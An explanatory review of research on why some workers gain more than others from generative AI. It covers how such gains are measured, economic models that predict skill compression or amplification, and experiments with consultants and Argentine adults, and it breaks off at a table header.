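# Why some workers gain far more from AI assistance than others

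## How gains from AI are measured and compared

Generative AI tools, which produce text, computer code or answers on request, usually raise the average output of workers who use them. But two people who do the same job with the same tool can gain very different amounts, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which workers gain more. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in who gains, and some comes from how gains are measured.

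The best-known evidence that AI helps less skilled workers most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a business-software company that introduced a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. With the tool, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more customer problems an hour, while the rate for the most skilled fifth barely changed. Records of AI coding tools seem to show the opposite pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users who showed little grasp of the problem reached a verified success, one with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with an intermediate grasp or better.

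These two cases involve different kinds of tools. An assistant suggests text, code or answers, which the worker uses or rejects. The support tool, for example, proposed replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. An agent carries out many steps by itself after an instruction. Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands, taking around ten actions for each message from the user.

AI compresses skill differences when it narrows the performance gap between stronger and weaker workers, and amplifies them when it widens that gap. The customer-support result is an example of compression. The Claude Code result looks like amplification but is not, strictly, evidence of either, because nobody observed the same people doing the same work without the agent. Users who understood their problem well would presumably have finished more of those projects than other users even without AI.

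### How a study finds uneven gains

Researchers can show that AI helped one group more than another only if they know how each group would have done without it. They therefore need to measure baseline performance, which is how well a worker does the task without AI, measured before or apart from the AI condition. Comparisons that leave it out can mislead, as a trip-planning experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows. People received misleading AI advice in six versions of the task, and their average final scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, a spread that appeared to depend on the version's complexity. Much of that spread was already present in the answers people gave before they saw any advice, and once the researchers adjusted for those answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant.

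Researchers usually choose at random who gets the AI. With enough people, the groups with and without it will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their results is due to the AI. Researchers then estimate the AI's effect separately for stronger and weaker workers and compare the two.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, show how the parts fit together. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina: 654 who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree, and 520 high-school graduates who had completed less than that or never started one. Everyone answered an email from a fictional boss, diagnosing a business problem from a short report and proposing a solution. The platform assigned people at random to work alone or with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.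 The researchers then fitted this equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (higher education) + β₂ × (AI access) + β₃ × (higher education × AI access) + error

Each bracket equals 1 if it applies to the person and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the education gap among people without AI. β₂ is the effect of AI access on the lower-education group, and β₂ + β₃ is its effect on the higher-education group. β₃ is therefore the difference between the two effects. It is negative if the higher-education group gains less from AI (compression) and positive if that group gains more (amplification).

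Cruces and colleagues measure scores in standard deviations, based on the spread of scores among lower-education participants without AI. Without AI, higher-education participants scored 0.548 higher than lower-education participants (β₁). AI raised lower-education participants' scores by 1.242 (β₂) and narrowed the gap by 0.408 (β₃ = −0.408). The gap with AI was therefore 0.548 − 0.408, or about 0.14, roughly three quarters smaller than without it.

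The experiment randomly assigned access to the AI assistant, but not university education. It establishes that access raised scores in both education groups, and more in one than the other. It cannot establish that schooling caused this difference, because people with more schooling also differ in other ways. For instance, more of them had used AI before (77% against 68%).

The difference between the two effects also needs its own test. After the main task, the Argentine participants answered a few questions without AI. Those who had access to the assistant earlier did better than those who hadn't, by a statistically significant 0.171 standard deviations in the lower-education group and a non-significant 0.071 in the higher-education group. But the difference between these gains, 0.1 standard deviations, could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.398), so the results don't establish that only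 the less educated kept a benefit.

Having access to an assistant is also different from using it. About 84% of the people who had the assistant used it, and about 13% of those meant to work alone appear to have used some other AI. Figures such as 1.242 therefore measure the effect of offering the tool when people are given a tutorial and the chat window is beside the task.

### Relative and absolute gaps

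When one worker starts out much more productive than another, whether the gap between them narrows can depend entirely on how it is calculated.

| Units per hour | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker | 2 | 2.6 | +0.6 (30%) |
| Stronger worker | 5 | 5.75 | +0.75 (15%) |
| Ratio of stronger to weaker | 2.5 | 2.2 | falls |
| Absolute gap | 3.0 | 3.15 | grows |

A researcher who compares percentage gains will report compression, while one who compares gains in units will report amplification, and both are correct. Percentages suit questions about relative pay when pay follows output, but a manager with a single license to assign should compare units, because the stronger worker would produce 0.75 extra units an hour with it and the weaker one only 0.6.

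For the absolute gap to shrink as well, the weaker worker's percentage gain must exceed the stronger worker's by a factor larger than the initial ratio of their output. That ratio is 2.5 here, so the weaker worker would have to gain more than 37.5%. In the customer-support study, the bottom fifth of workers gained about half a resolved problem an hour and the top fifth gained nothing detectable, so the gap shrank in both absolute and relative terms.

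In some cases, the group that gains more in absolute terms gains less in proportion. Clancy's *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* describes research by Nagaraj (2022) on gold mining after 1972, when satellite photographs of the ground became cheaply available. Where regulatory and institutional barriers were low or moderate, established firms added more new discoveries than junior firms did. But junior firms had been making fewer discoveries to begin with, so they gained more in proportion, and their share of all discoveries rose.

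Percentage gains are even less reliable when the output is a grade. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), 385 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on product-development tasks with or without the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Human graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4, and AI plus a short training session added about 1.5 points, a gain of 34%. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, it gave the group without AI an average of 7.1, and AI plus training added about 1.35 points, a gain of 19%. The gain in points was nearly the same, but the percentage was almost halved because GPT-4 gave higher grades to the group without AI.

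The measured effect on a gap between workers also depends on the outcome chosen. In the Argentine experiment, the gap between education groups closed on scores but not on time. The assistant saved the lower-education group about one minute and the higher-education group about one and a half, out of more than ten. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not suggest that the gap narrowed.

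### Drift toward the average, and scales with a top

A test score reflects both ability and luck, so some people score at the top or bottom partly because they had a good or bad day. If everyone takes a second test, the top group will on average score lower and the bottom group higher, even without any help. This is called regression to the mean. If people use AI on the second test, this effect looks like skill compression.

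In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each and let a random half use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second. Grades drifted toward the average even without ChatGPT. Among people who never had it, the correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41, so a person who scored one standard deviation above average on the first task could expect to score only about 0.41 standard deviations above average on the second. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14.

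In Noy and Zhang's experiment, about 86% of the early advantage vanished among ChatGPT users, but about 59% also vanished in the control group. Without a control group, Noy and Zhang might have credited the AI with the full 86%. The AI lowered the correlation between early and later performance from 0.41 to 0.14. That is still a big effect, large enough to remove about two thirds of the inequality that would otherwise have persisted.

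Drift is a reason for caution about one of the most quoted results in the field, that the weaker half of the Boston consultants improved by 43% with GPT-4 and the stronger half by 17%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues sorted AI users into halves by their grade on one opening exercise, then compared that grade with the same people's grade on the later tasks. They used the control group to estimate the average effect, but not in this comparison. Some of the difference between the halves is probably drift, and the comparison can't show how much.

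Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by averaging three months of performance data before sorting support workers. They also plotted output over time for the top, middle and bottom thirds. Regression to the mean would have pulled the top third's output down after the tool arrived, but it rose along with that of the other groups. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) addresses a more severe form of this problem, using data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. If the same unassisted reading is used to measure both a radiologist's ability and the gain from AI, one careless reading makes the radiologist look weaker and the AI look more helpful. Martin therefore measures each radiologist's ability using only their readings of other patients. More accurate radiologists still gained somewhat less from AI, though on this measure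 alone the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

A scale with a maximum score causes a different distortion. If a test stops at 10, a worker who scores 9 unaided can improve by only one point, while a worker who scores 4 can improve by six. An AI that can score 9 by itself will then narrow the gap almost automatically, however much it might have helped the stronger worker on a harder task. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that 13% of the lower-education group and 21% of the higher-education group reached the top band of scores with AI. The ceiling therefore does not explain their result, but it may exaggerate it slightly, since the higher-education workers in the top band had hardly any room left to improve.

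Sometimes the work itself, rather than the test, limits how well workers can do. A support worker, for example, cannot do better than resolve the customer's problem. The best workers then have little room to improve on that measure, and any gains they make will show up elsewhere, such as in time saved. In Noy and Zhang's study, high scorers kept the same grades with ChatGPT and saved about ten minutes.

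### What "skill" means

Researchers use "skill" to mean quite different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure it by past performance, ranking workers within each employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. They treat tenure, the number of months in the job, separately, and hold each constant while estimating the effect of the other, since a new hire can outperform a veteran.

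Cruces and colleagues group workers by education. They point out that companies tend to hire people with similar schooling for a given job, so a study inside one company is unlikely to find an education gap. Education also works as a measure of skill only where it predicts baseline performance. They cite Haslberger and colleagues (2025), who tested a representative sample of working-age people in the UK and found no difference by education without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to narrow.

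General ability is how well someone does across many kinds of task. It is hard to judge from a single exercise, although Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe consultants as "top-half-skill" based on one. Task expertise is much narrower. It means command of the particular problem at hand, rather than job title, education or years of experience. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce is an expert at that task.

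The gap between workers depends on how they are grouped, even within one set of records. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When people were grouped by task expertise instead, the success rate roughly doubled from those with little expertise to those with a moderate amount. The support workers and the Claude Code users were sorted on different traits, so a person could rank low on one and high on the other.

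### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments in which everyone does the same task give the strongest evidence that AI caused a gain, but only for those people, that task and that model. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas (2026) argues that these experiments measure potential gains. The researchers supply the tool, the task and often a lesson, which removes the adoption margin, meaning whether, how much, for what and how well people with access to AI use it. Imas finds that when workers decide these things for themselves, AI often no longer narrows the gaps between them. Even with assigned tasks, some of the randomized trials reviewed in *AI and jobs* (2025) found that gaps persisted or widened, especially where the task was ambiguous or called for judgment.

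Comparing workers on a shared task also leaves out most of the labor market. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that work differs between occupations and between juniors and seniors in the same occupation, and that a firm may give a task entirely to AI instead of using it to help a worker. Performance gaps within a task can narrow while pay inequality widens.

Experiments that assign access at random and let workers decide how to use the tool come closer to ordinary conditions. They are harder to interpret, because a poor result may come from bad advice or from a user who asked about the wrong problem. Studies of company rollouts follow real work for months, but managers seldom assign access at random. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support workers who eventually got the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for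 those who never got it. The study therefore compared each worker's change over time with the change among colleagues who did not yet have access. This comparison is valid if both groups' performance would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

Usage records cover enormous numbers of real tasks but usually include no comparison with work done without AI. Anthropic compared sessions of the same type, subject, month and estimated value, which makes the comparison fairer. But an AI model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so clear writing alone may raise both ratings. Surveys also reach people who never use the tool, whom usage records miss, but they measure only the gains that respondents believe they made.

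All of these estimates also depend on which AI model was available at the time. GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 were far weaker than current AI models, which may easily do tasks that the earlier ones could not. Economic models do not become outdated in this way because they don't measure anything. Economists use them to work out the conditions under which weaker or stronger workers should gain more, and so what to look for in the data.

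## What economic models predict about who gains

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of generative AI at work. Seven found that it narrowed the output gap between stronger and weaker workers, and three found that it widened the gap. The paper presents a model in which the same technology can do either, so these findings need not contradict each other. In the model, the result depends on how good the AI is compared with the workers, and on whether people who are good at one part of the job are also good at the rest.

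### A job with two tasks

In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and every worker does both. A support worker, for instance, has to diagnose a customer's problem and then explain the solution. Each worker has a fixed skill in each task, and in the simplest version

output = √(skill in task 1 × skill in task 2)

The formula multiplies the two skills, so the tasks are complements, and an improvement in one adds more output for a worker who is good at the other. Quadrupling a worker's skill in task 1 doubles their output, which adds one unit for someone who was producing one and five for someone who was producing five.

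Now add an AI that can do task 1 by itself. Its capability is a number on the same scale as the workers' skills, and workers hand over the task only if the AI is better at it than they are:

output = √(max(own skill in task 1, AI capability) × skill in task 2)

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 3 in task 1 and 6 in task 2, and a weak worker has 1 and 2.

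| AI capability in task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 8.49 | 4.90 | 3.59 | 1.73 |

Until the AI's capability reaches 3, only the weak worker uses it, so the gap between the two workers' outputs shrinks. Beyond 3, both workers hand over task 1 and differ only in their skill at task 2. Each further improvement in the AI then raises both outputs by the same percentage, which adds more units to the strong worker's output. The gap therefore grows again, and it passes its original size when the AI's capability reaches about 7.5. The ratio of their outputs stays below its original level, at √(6/2), or about 1.73, because it now depends only on their skills in task 2.

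An early result is therefore a poor guide to what will happen as the AI improves. A company that ran a trial with an AI of capability 2 would see the gap shrink by a fifth. If it kept upgrading the AI, the gap would eventually be wider than before the trial, even with the same workers and the same job. In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers again report that the gap falls and then rises in many of the cases they study.

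The gap grows again because the tasks are complements. If output were the average of the two skills, the gap would start at 3, fall to 2 when the AI reached a capability of 3, and stay there, since a better AI would add the same amount to each worker's output. Benzell and Myers find the same fall and rise with a more general formula that lets the tasks be easier or harder to substitute for each other.

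The gap can close completely if AI takes over both tasks. An AI with a capability of 3 in task 1 and 6 in task 2 would bring the weak worker level with the strong one. But the workers end up equal only because the economic model has no third task that people still have to do. Most jobs include such tasks, and workers will differ in how well they do them.

### Workers with opposite strengths

In the example above, the strong worker was better at both tasks. If the strong worker instead has skills of 3 and 1, and the weak worker 1 and 2, their outputs are 1.73 and 1.41, a gap of 0.32. An AI with a capability of 1.5 at task 2 helps only the strong worker, whose output rises to 2.12. The weak worker is already better than the AI at task 2 and stays at 1.41. The gap more than doubles, to 0.71, without narrowing first.

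If the AI does task 1 instead, the weak worker benefits first and catches up with the strong worker when the AI's capability reaches 1.5. At a capability of about 2.1, the gap is 0.32 again, but the weak worker now produces more. A researcher who compared only the spread of output before and after would see no change.

To predict the direction of change, researchers need to know whether the same people tend to be good at both tasks. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the verbal and math scores of 1,618 employed Americans on the SAT, a college admission test. The correlation was between about 0.3 and 0.5 in the information sector and legal services, and close to 0.8 in some other fields, but they found no industry or occupation in which it was negative. In the studies they review, however, the correlation between social and manual skills is between −0.4 and −0.6.

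Most of the early experiments found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. This may be because the AI did cognitive work, in which people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and it was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best.

However, test scores across a country may be a poor guide to the workers in one company. Suppose a firm hires only workers who produce √6, or 2.45 units. It might hire one with skills of 1 and 6 and another with skills of 6 and 1, so the worker who is better at one task is worse at the other. The two start out with equal output, but an AI that does task 1 with a capability of 3 raises the first worker's output to 4.24 and leaves the second's at 2.45. Benzell and Myers show that if firms sort workers perfectly by output, skills within each firm are negatively correlated even when they are positively correlated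 in the population. Real firms sort workers less strictly, which weakens the effect, and it would disappear if firms hired at random.

### Which stage coding has reached

Applying the economic model to a real job means comparing the AI's capability with the workers' skills. For software, some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. For self-contained coding work with a checkable answer, AI therefore seems to have reached or passed a capability of 3 in the table.

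If so, differences in coding skill no longer matter much on that kind of work, and better models should add most to the output of people who are best at the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and noticing when the result is wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users who understood their problem succeeded more often, which fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because there was no comparison with unaided work.

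AI is weaker at the rest of the job. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set.

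METR's comparisons with people are limited because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates and few of its tasks call for judgment, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). AI is probably better than the best people at many well-defined coding problems but still worse than them at some work in large, unfamiliar or poorly specified projects.

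Researchers could test the model's main prediction by giving people AI models of different strength and comparing the gains of stronger and weaker workers. METR piloted the first half of such a test in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that further trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. A larger trial that also measured everyone's baseline performance could show whether the better model widened the gap between stronger and weaker workers.

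### Whether workers know when the AI is better

Benzell and Myers assume that workers use the AI whenever it beats their own skill and never otherwise, so nobody in their model can do worse with AI than without it. In some experiments people did do worse, which Benzell and Myers say casts doubt on the assumption.

Mistakes about when to use the AI can widen or narrow the gap between workers. In the earlier example, the strong worker has skills of 3 and 6 and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. If the AI's capability in task 1 is 2 and the strong worker wrongly relies on it, their output drops from 4.24 to 3.46, and the gap is 1.46 instead of the 2.24 that correct use would produce. A researcher would report more compression, but part of it would come from harm to the strong worker. If the AI's capability is 6 and only the strong worker trusts it, the gap is 4.59, compared with 2.54 if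 both workers used it.

Workers can follow the rule only if they know how good the AI is at the task and how good they are themselves. The AI's ability is hard to judge because it does some tasks well and others that seem equally difficult badly. Researchers call the uneven boundary between these tasks the capability frontier. How closely workers' beliefs about their own ability match their actual ability is called their calibration. Knowing when to use AI is in effect another skill, and Benzell and Myers acknowledge that their predictions become less clear if people who are good at it tend to be worse at the job's other tasks.

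The model also doesn't allow for a worker and an AI doing a task better together than either could alone, as when someone corrects an AI's draft. And it assumes that workers spend the same effort on each task as before, although many would shift the time they save to other work. Benzell and Myers expect this to move the points at which the gap switches between widening and narrowing, but not to remove them.

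### Scarce expertise, judgment and simpler tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automating some of an occupation's tasks depends on whether the remaining work requires more expertise or less. If software takes over data entry at an accounting firm, for example, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and its pay rises. If the software instead answers the difficult tax questions, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls even though each accountant gets more done.

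A task that is routine in one occupation may be the most demanding part of another. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same automation technology can therefore raise barriers to elite occupations while opening up others.

Benzell and Myers hold the set of workers fixed, so an AI that does the hard part of the job benefits the weak worker in their example. Autor and Thompson let other people enter the occupation, so the weak worker would produce more but would also compete with people who previously could not do the job.

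Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model people who use cognitive tools, such as AI, to improve a piece of work step by step. The tools replace skill in carrying out the work. In the model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, the ability to see that something is worth starting or improving. A person who notices ten useful changes benefits more from easier execution than a person who notices two. Whether tools raise the value of other kinds of judgment depends on the type of tool.

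This predicts an advantage for people with good ideas about what to do, but not whether the gap between workers will narrow or widen. If the best programmers also see the most opportunities, easier execution will eventually widen their lead. If the best ideas come from a sales manager who cannot program, that manager may overtake some of the programmers. As in Benzell and Myers's model, the result depends on how skills are distributed among workers.

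In an earlier model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, better AI made judgment more valuable only if the judgment was not too difficult. They treated AI as a way to make better predictions, and judgment as working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add a process they call simplification, in which AI lowers the skill that a task requires. In their model, a person's output on a task is

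output = time spent × productivity of human work on the task × match between the person's skills and the task's requirements

AI can raise the productivity term, which helps everyone who does the task by the same proportion. It can automate the task, so people no longer spend time on it. Or it can lower the task's skill requirements, which helps less skilled workers most, because more skilled workers already met them.

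Althoff and Reichardt combined decades of data on the skills, jobs and wages of a group of Americans with ratings, generated by AI language models, of how AI could affect each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. Simpler tasks account for most of the fall in inequality, while automation and the general rise in productivity account for most of the wage growth. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and math skills keep much of theirs. People in the model learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so when tasks become simpler, they learn less and average skill falls.

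These figures assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, which they estimate are highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. In this model, whether workers adopt AI matters far more for growth than for inequality.

Althoff and Reichardt included simplification because experiments such as those of Noy and Zhang and of Cruces and colleagues found that weaker or less educated workers gained most. If Benzell and Myers are right, some of those gains may not last beyond an early stage of AI progress. However, Althoff and Reichardt find that inequality falls in scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and they checked their ratings against expert assessments, experimental results and changes in the skills listed in job advertisements.

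The two models also conflict less than they seem to, because Althoff and Reichardt measure inequality as a ratio. In the first worked example, where the strong worker is better at both tasks, the ratio falls and never rises again, even though the gap in units does rise again. The models conflict more when workers have opposite strengths. In that example, an AI that keeps improving at task 2 raises the ratio from 1.22 to 1.73.

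### From performance gaps to wage gaps

Even if AI permanently narrows the gaps between workers in the same job, wage inequality may not fall, because much of it lies between jobs. Suppose two workers in the same office job earn $25 and $35 an hour, and a home care worker earns $15. AI raises the output of both office workers, but helps the weaker one more. Their pay rises with their output, to $35 and $40, while the care worker still earns $15. The gap between the office workers has halved, from $10 to $5, but the best-paid of the three now earns 2.7 times as much as the worst-paid, up from 2.3 times.

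In the real economy, AI may well help well-paid occupations more. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), as summarized by Lichtinger, find suggestive evidence that generative AI's predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise. These predicted gains tend to widen wage differences.

Entry into occupations has the opposite effect. If AI made the office job easy enough for the care worker to learn, office workers would face more competition, and their pay might rise by less or even fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger constructed an index of how far AI lowers the expertise needed to enter each occupation, and found that easier entry narrows wage gaps. They expect the net result to vary across the economy, depending on which effect is stronger. Althoff and Reichardt are more confident that wage inequality will fall, largely because simplification is so strong in their model.

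Pay also depends on whether a firm still wants someone to do the work. In a 2025 paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that had not adopted it, while senior employment hardly changed. If a firm kept its best junior staff, gave them AI and hired no others, the performance gap among its employees could shrink while the people it would otherwise have hired earned nothing there.

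In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI that doesn't replace workers and helps only those with the expertise to use it. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, the gains go to them, which tends to increase wage inequality. The more people have this expertise, the smaller the increase in inequality and the larger the gain in overall productivity. In a second model, AI changes which tasks people can do with their existing skills. Productivity then depends most on the tasks that too few people can do, because these limit overall output, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A better AI tool can therefore raise productivity while either increasing or reducing inequality.

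## Experiments in which everyone does the same task

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran the first prominent experiment to give professionals set tasks with and without generative AI. The 453 participants wrote documents typical of their own occupations and could earn more by writing them well. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised average quality by 18%, and people with low grades on their first task gained most. Two weeks later, people who had been offered ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs.

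Noy and Zhang tested only writing, which ChatGPT already did well, so they could not show what happens when people use AI for a task it does badly.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed their study of Boston Consulting Group consultants to cover both cases. They recruited 758 people, about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Most of the recruits were early in their careers.

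One group of 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. They completed up to 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4 gave useful answers to them from simple prompts. The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get this problem wrong when someone simply pasted in the instructions and files.

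Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well. Consultants had an incentive to do well, because the firm told supervisors who the top fifth were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counts toward their annual bonus.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
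|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe questions** | | | |
| Average grade (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand problem** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe questions, consultants with GPT-4 did better work, finished more of it and worked faster. GPT-4 alone raised grades by 1.31 points, and the overview added about 0.18 more (p = 0.014). Three design students with footwear experience graded the answers again and found slightly larger gains, of 36% for GPT-4 and 39% for GPT-4 with the overview. But when design students judged only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gains were 12% and 14%. AI seems to have improved the business writing and analysis as a whole more than the originality of the product.

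The well-known figures of 43% for the weaker half of the AI users and 17% for the stronger half come from these questions. Drift toward the average probably explains part of that difference. Another reason for caution is that a consultant who scored one point higher on the opening exercise scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe questions, which suggests that the exercise was a rough guide to skill. That estimate pools people with and without AI, though, so it reflects both drift and any real narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger consultants.

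Grades did not bunch together when consultants used AI. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview, or about 10%, 11% and 9% of the average grade. Weaker consultants may well have caught up with stronger ones while new differences opened between people who used the tool well and people who used it badly. Some of the spread could also come from the AI's own uneven answers. A smaller gap between people who started out strong and weak therefore does not guarantee that a team's work will be more uniform.

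On the brand problem, by contrast, consultants did worse with AI. Without it, 84% recommended the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. The overview had helped most on the shoe questions, but the group that received it did worst here. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant at the usual threshold, however (p = 0.08). The overview group also spent the least time on the problem. This is consistent with their trusting the AI more, but the researchers did not control how long people spent, so they cannot say whether haste caused the errors.

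Wrong answers written with AI were also more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, who averaged 5.3.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that the consultants could not easily tell which tasks were within the AI's capabilities, even when the work was familiar. They named the boundary of those capabilities the "jagged technological frontier". An AI that leads people to a wrong answer can harm only those who would have been right without it, so on such tasks it may narrow the gap by making strong workers worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention a law school study by Choi and Schwarcz (2024) that seems to show a similar pattern, in which AI helped the weakest students a great deal in exams while the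 strongest did worse with it.

The study has only one task beyond the frontier, which the researchers designed so that a 2023 model would fail. Current models are far better, and the researchers expect each new release to bring more tasks inside the frontier, so the exact losses are out of date. The lasting finding is that skilled professionals made mistakes by following the AI, even though they had money at stake and were free to ignore it.

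### People with different schooling

Boston Consulting Group hires about 1% of its applicants, so we can learn little from a study of its consultants about people with very different backgrounds. Cruces and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 Argentine adults through survey companies.

The fictional boss's email was about a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance store, and came with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Cruces and colleagues tested the task beforehand to make sure less educated participants would find it hard but could finish it alone. The best answers earned 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

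Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded every answer ten times against a detailed rubric, and the researchers averaged the results. To check the AI's grades, two economics students graded a random tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used the assistant. The correlations between their grades and the AI's were all above 0.9. An independent researcher who devised other grading methods also found that the assistant narrowed the education gap.

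With AI, the gap between the more and less educated groups shrank from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. The remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.110), but the estimate is also compatible with a gap of up to about 0.3. One part of the score was identifying the root cause of the business problem. Without AI, 50% of the less educated group and 65% of the more educated group did so, compared with 84% and 88% with AI. The gaps in writing and content shrank by similar proportions, so the assistant did more than improve the writing.

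Access to an AI assistant affected scores more than education did. Less educated participants with the assistant scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated participants without it.

Only 65% of eligible people finished the experiment, but this is unlikely to have produced the result, because people with and without the assistant dropped out at similar rates in both education groups. A more serious reason for caution is that the experiment made the assistant very easy to use. The researchers had already loaded the business report into it, and participants got a tutorial on explaining what they wanted. At work, people often have to choose and gather the relevant material themselves, and those who understand the problem are likely to do this better. Cruces and colleagues expect the advantage for less educated workers to weaken or reverse on tasks that depend more on dealing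 with other people or on other skills AI lacks. They add that better AI could also change the pattern.

### How people used the assistant

The platform recorded every conversation, so Cruces and colleagues could check whether the two education groups used the assistant differently. Among the 471 people who used it, the two groups used it about equally. People sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. In about two thirds of cases, they told the assistant to draft the reply.

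More educated users gave fuller instructions about how the assistant should reason through the problem. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the task in an organized way. Overall, 64% of users pasted the assistant's text into their answer unchanged, and less educated users were 10 points more likely to do so. More educated users more often paraphrased the text or combined it with their own writing.

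Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain why the education gap did not close completely. Their measures of how people used the assistant account for 49% of the variation in users' scores. But this is a correlation, and someone who understands the problem will probably both write a better request and give a better answer. The consultant study provides better evidence because the researchers chose at random who received the prompting overview. The overview had an effect on the shoe questions, but it was small compared with the effect of having GPT-4 at all.

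Relying heavily on the assistant did not hurt people's performance while they had it. Cruces and colleagues divided everyone with access into four groups, by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the median and whether they asked for help with more or fewer parts of it.

| Time on task | Help from AI | Score on the task | Score afterward, without AI |
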